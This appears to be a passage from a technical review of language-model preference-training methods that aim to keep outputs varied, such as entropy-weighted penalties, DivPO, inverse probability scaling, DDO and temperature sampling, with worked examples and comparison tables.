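
maximise: average score + τ × entropy + β × average of log reference(y)

The best policy is then

policy(y) = reference(y)^(β/τ) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

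If τ equals β, the formula is the usual one. In the example where 60% of people prefer A, the usual policy with β = 0.1 writes A 98.3% of the time. Raising τ to 0.2 lowers this to 88%, and at τ = 1 it is 60%, whatever the value of β. Raising τ above β also evens out the probabilities of equally good responses. If the reference model solves problems by algebra nine times as often as by geometry, setting τ to twice β reduces the ratio to three to one, while the ordinary penalty would keep it at nine to one.

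The same idea works in DPO, with the loss

−log σ( τ log(policy(a)/policy(b)) − β log(reference(a)/reference(b)) )

This requires no extra computation. However, the exponent β/τ raises the relative probability of all responses to which the reference model assigned low probability, including nonsense. For example, when β/τ = 1/2, a garbled response that was a million times less likely than a good one becomes only a thousand times less likely, before the reward scores are taken into account. The reward model then has to score such text accurately to keep it rare.

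### Favouring rare responses

DivPO (Lanchantin et al., 2025) changes which responses form the preference pair. It first separates good responses from bad ones, then uses a rare good response as the preferred one and a common bad response as the rejected one. Ordinary selection prefers the highest-scoring response, which is often the kind the model already writes. However, reward models are least reliable on rare responses. If a reward model overrates one, the inflated score may lead DivPO to select it, while a pessimistic method would avoid it.

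Inverse probability scaling, the 2026 method of Sinha and colleagues, applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It divides each response's reward by the share of the current group of samples that gave the same answer. In their idealised model, the adjustable number behind each answer's probability (its logit) then changes at the rate

r(answer) − policy(answer) × sum of the rewards for all answers

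Suppose answers 1 and 2 both earn a reward of 1, and the policy writes answer 1 75% of the time and answer 2 the other 25%. The rate is 1 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5 for answer 1 and 1 − 0.25 × 2 = +0.5 for answer 2, so the policy moves back towards an even split. It settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on puzzles with several valid answers and measured the share of those answers that the model found. Compared with the standard method, GRPO, that share rose from 16% to 44% on causal reasoning, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules. On the causal puzzles, it ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the cap on the scaling.

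The method is hard to use in RLHF on chat responses for two reasons. First, it needs to count identical answers, but 16 stories are nearly always 16 different texts. Each story then has a share of 1/16, and dividing by that share doesn't change their relative rewards. Developers would first have to group the stories by theme or plot. Second, reward-model scores have no natural zero. Scores of 1 and 2 lead to shares of 33% and 67%, but adding 5 to both scores leads to shares of 46% and 54%, even though every preference stays the same. Sinha and colleagues also say the method doesn't apply directly to PPO with a learned critic, a network that estimates future reward.

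### Training on several successful routes

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents DDO, a method for training agents on tasks that take many steps, such as buying a laptop charger online. DDO starts with a successful attempt and returns to up to five points along it. At each point, a much larger model suggests up to three different actions and carries each one through to the end of the task. This produces a set of alternatives from the same situation, each labelled a success or a failure.

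DDO uses the ordinary DPO loss when it compares a success with a failure. When both actions succeed, it sets a target ratio between their probabilities instead of preferring one. By default, the target is the square root of the reference model's ratio, so nine to one becomes three to one. Doubling the weight on entropy flattens ratios in the same way, but DDO does this only between actions that are known to succeed, so it doesn't make nonsense more likely.

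The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on simulated navigation, rule puzzles and online shopping. They counted the different successful strategies and divided by the number of attempts:

| Method | Sampling temperature | Tasks solved | Different successful strategies per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after SFT | 0.6 | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.6 | 68% | 0.31 |
| DivPO, two adapted versions | 0.6 | 67%, 69% | 0.32, 0.33 |
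| DPO | 1.5 | 67% | 0.39 |
| DDO | 0.6 | 76% | 0.40 |

The model trained with DPO solved slightly more tasks than the starting model but used fewer strategies, while the model trained with DDO solved more tasks and used more strategies. Every trained model learned from the same alternatives, so the difference comes from the loss. The variety was also useful when one action in a successful navigation attempt was replaced with a different one. The DDO model still finished 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the DPO model.

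Ko and colleagues adapted DivPO to a different kind of task, so its weak results here are little evidence of how it performs on stories. DDO requires a task that a program can rewind and mark as solved or failed, and conversations meet neither requirement.

### Fine-tuning towards the right amount of variety

Supervised fine-tuning can restore variety if the examples are varied. Skobelev and colleagues showed this with survey answers, and they also prove a general limit on how wrong a model's variety can be. Let C be the chance that two responses to the same prompt match. Then

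|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL(people, model)

If people split 60:40 between two answers, two people chosen at random give the same answer 52% of the time. If a model's KL divergence from people's answers is 0.01, its probability for each answer is off by at most 0.1, so two of its responses match no more than 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on enough human answers reduces this divergence, which brings the model's variety closer to people's, whether it started with too much or too little.

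In the programming tests, the programs from each of the four models were between 0.74 and 1.64 times as similar to one another as human solutions were before fine-tuning, which moved all four ratios towards 1. The models had already been instruction-tuned, so later training can undo at least some lost variety.

This approach needs many examples from the people whose range of answers the model should match. It also reproduces their mistakes, because the loss trains the model to match how often people give each answer, regardless of its quality. Later preference training could narrow the outputs again.

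### Recovering variety when sampling

Some methods leave the model unchanged, such as raising the temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes asking for several responses in one reply, each with an estimated probability, and drawing one of them. The idea is that a model that favors typical replies gives a typical story when asked for one, but varied stories when asked for five, because a typical list of stories is varied.

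Studies disagree about how much variety such methods can recover. Ko and colleagues found that raising DPO's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 brought its variety almost up to DDO's. The share of tasks solved fell by only one percentage point, though they describe this as sacrificing success. DPO still solved fewer tasks than DDO at every temperature. Karouzos and colleagues, by contrast, found that switching off a model's reasoning brought back little variety, and concluded that the narrowing was in the weights.

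These results are compatible, because the studies changed different things and the models had narrowed by different amounts. Suppose the choice between A and B comes down to one token. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so a model that writes A 98.3% of the time drops to 88%, while one that writes A 99.97% of the time drops only to 98.3%. Both models can still write B, but the second does so too rarely for a higher temperature to recover it.

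Higher temperatures also do more damage when a model writes a story than when an agent chooses between a few valid actions, because open-ended text has more ways to go wrong. If one sensible token has a probability of 99% and a hundred nonsensical ones have 0.01% each, doubling the temperature raises the total chance of nonsense from 1% to 50%.

Asking for several responses avoids this problem, but the model must be able to produce different ones on request. Dierking and colleagues found that longer preference training weakens a related ability, taking the side a prompt asks for. Prompting may therefore work well after light preference training but poorly after heavy training.

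### Gains that early stopping might explain

A method that beats DPO after three epochs may only be beating a policy that was better after one. The studies differ in how well they exclude this explanation:

| Method | Compared with | Could early stopping explain the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative data smoothing | Ordinary reward model at its lowest validation loss | Not early stopping of the reward model |
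| Hidden-state regularisation | Plain reward model after two epochs, when held-out loss had levelled off | Unlikely |
| Ensembles | One reward model after a fixed amount of optimisation | Partly |
| PEPO | Two other methods, each at its best epoch | Unlikely for those two methods |
| Iterated RLHF | First round at the same KL divergence | Unlikely |
| Importance weighting | DPO after one full epoch | Possibly |
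| Inverse probability scaling | GRPO with the same number of samples | Possibly |
| DDO | DPO after a fixed 5 or 15 epochs | Possibly |

For ensembles, the PPO results are more convincing than the best-of-n results. Coste and colleagues tested several KL penalties, which Gao and colleagues found to act much like early stopping. The cautious rules matched or beat a single reward model at every penalty, but their advantage was largest when the penalty was weak. A single reward model over-optimises most under a weak penalty, so stopping training in time would probably remove much of the difference.

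The table of best epochs for PEPO doesn't include DPO, and the importance-weighting study doesn't compare its method with DPO's best checkpoint either. Even if importance weighting only matched that checkpoint, it would save developers the work of finding it.

Methods meant to preserve diversity need a different baseline, because an earlier checkpoint usually has more variety but lower quality. Developers could plot quality against variety for every checkpoint of an ordinary run and check whether the new method beats them all. DDO comes closest to passing this test. It beat the starting model on both measures, so an earlier DPO checkpoint could match it only by solving far more tasks than the final one did.
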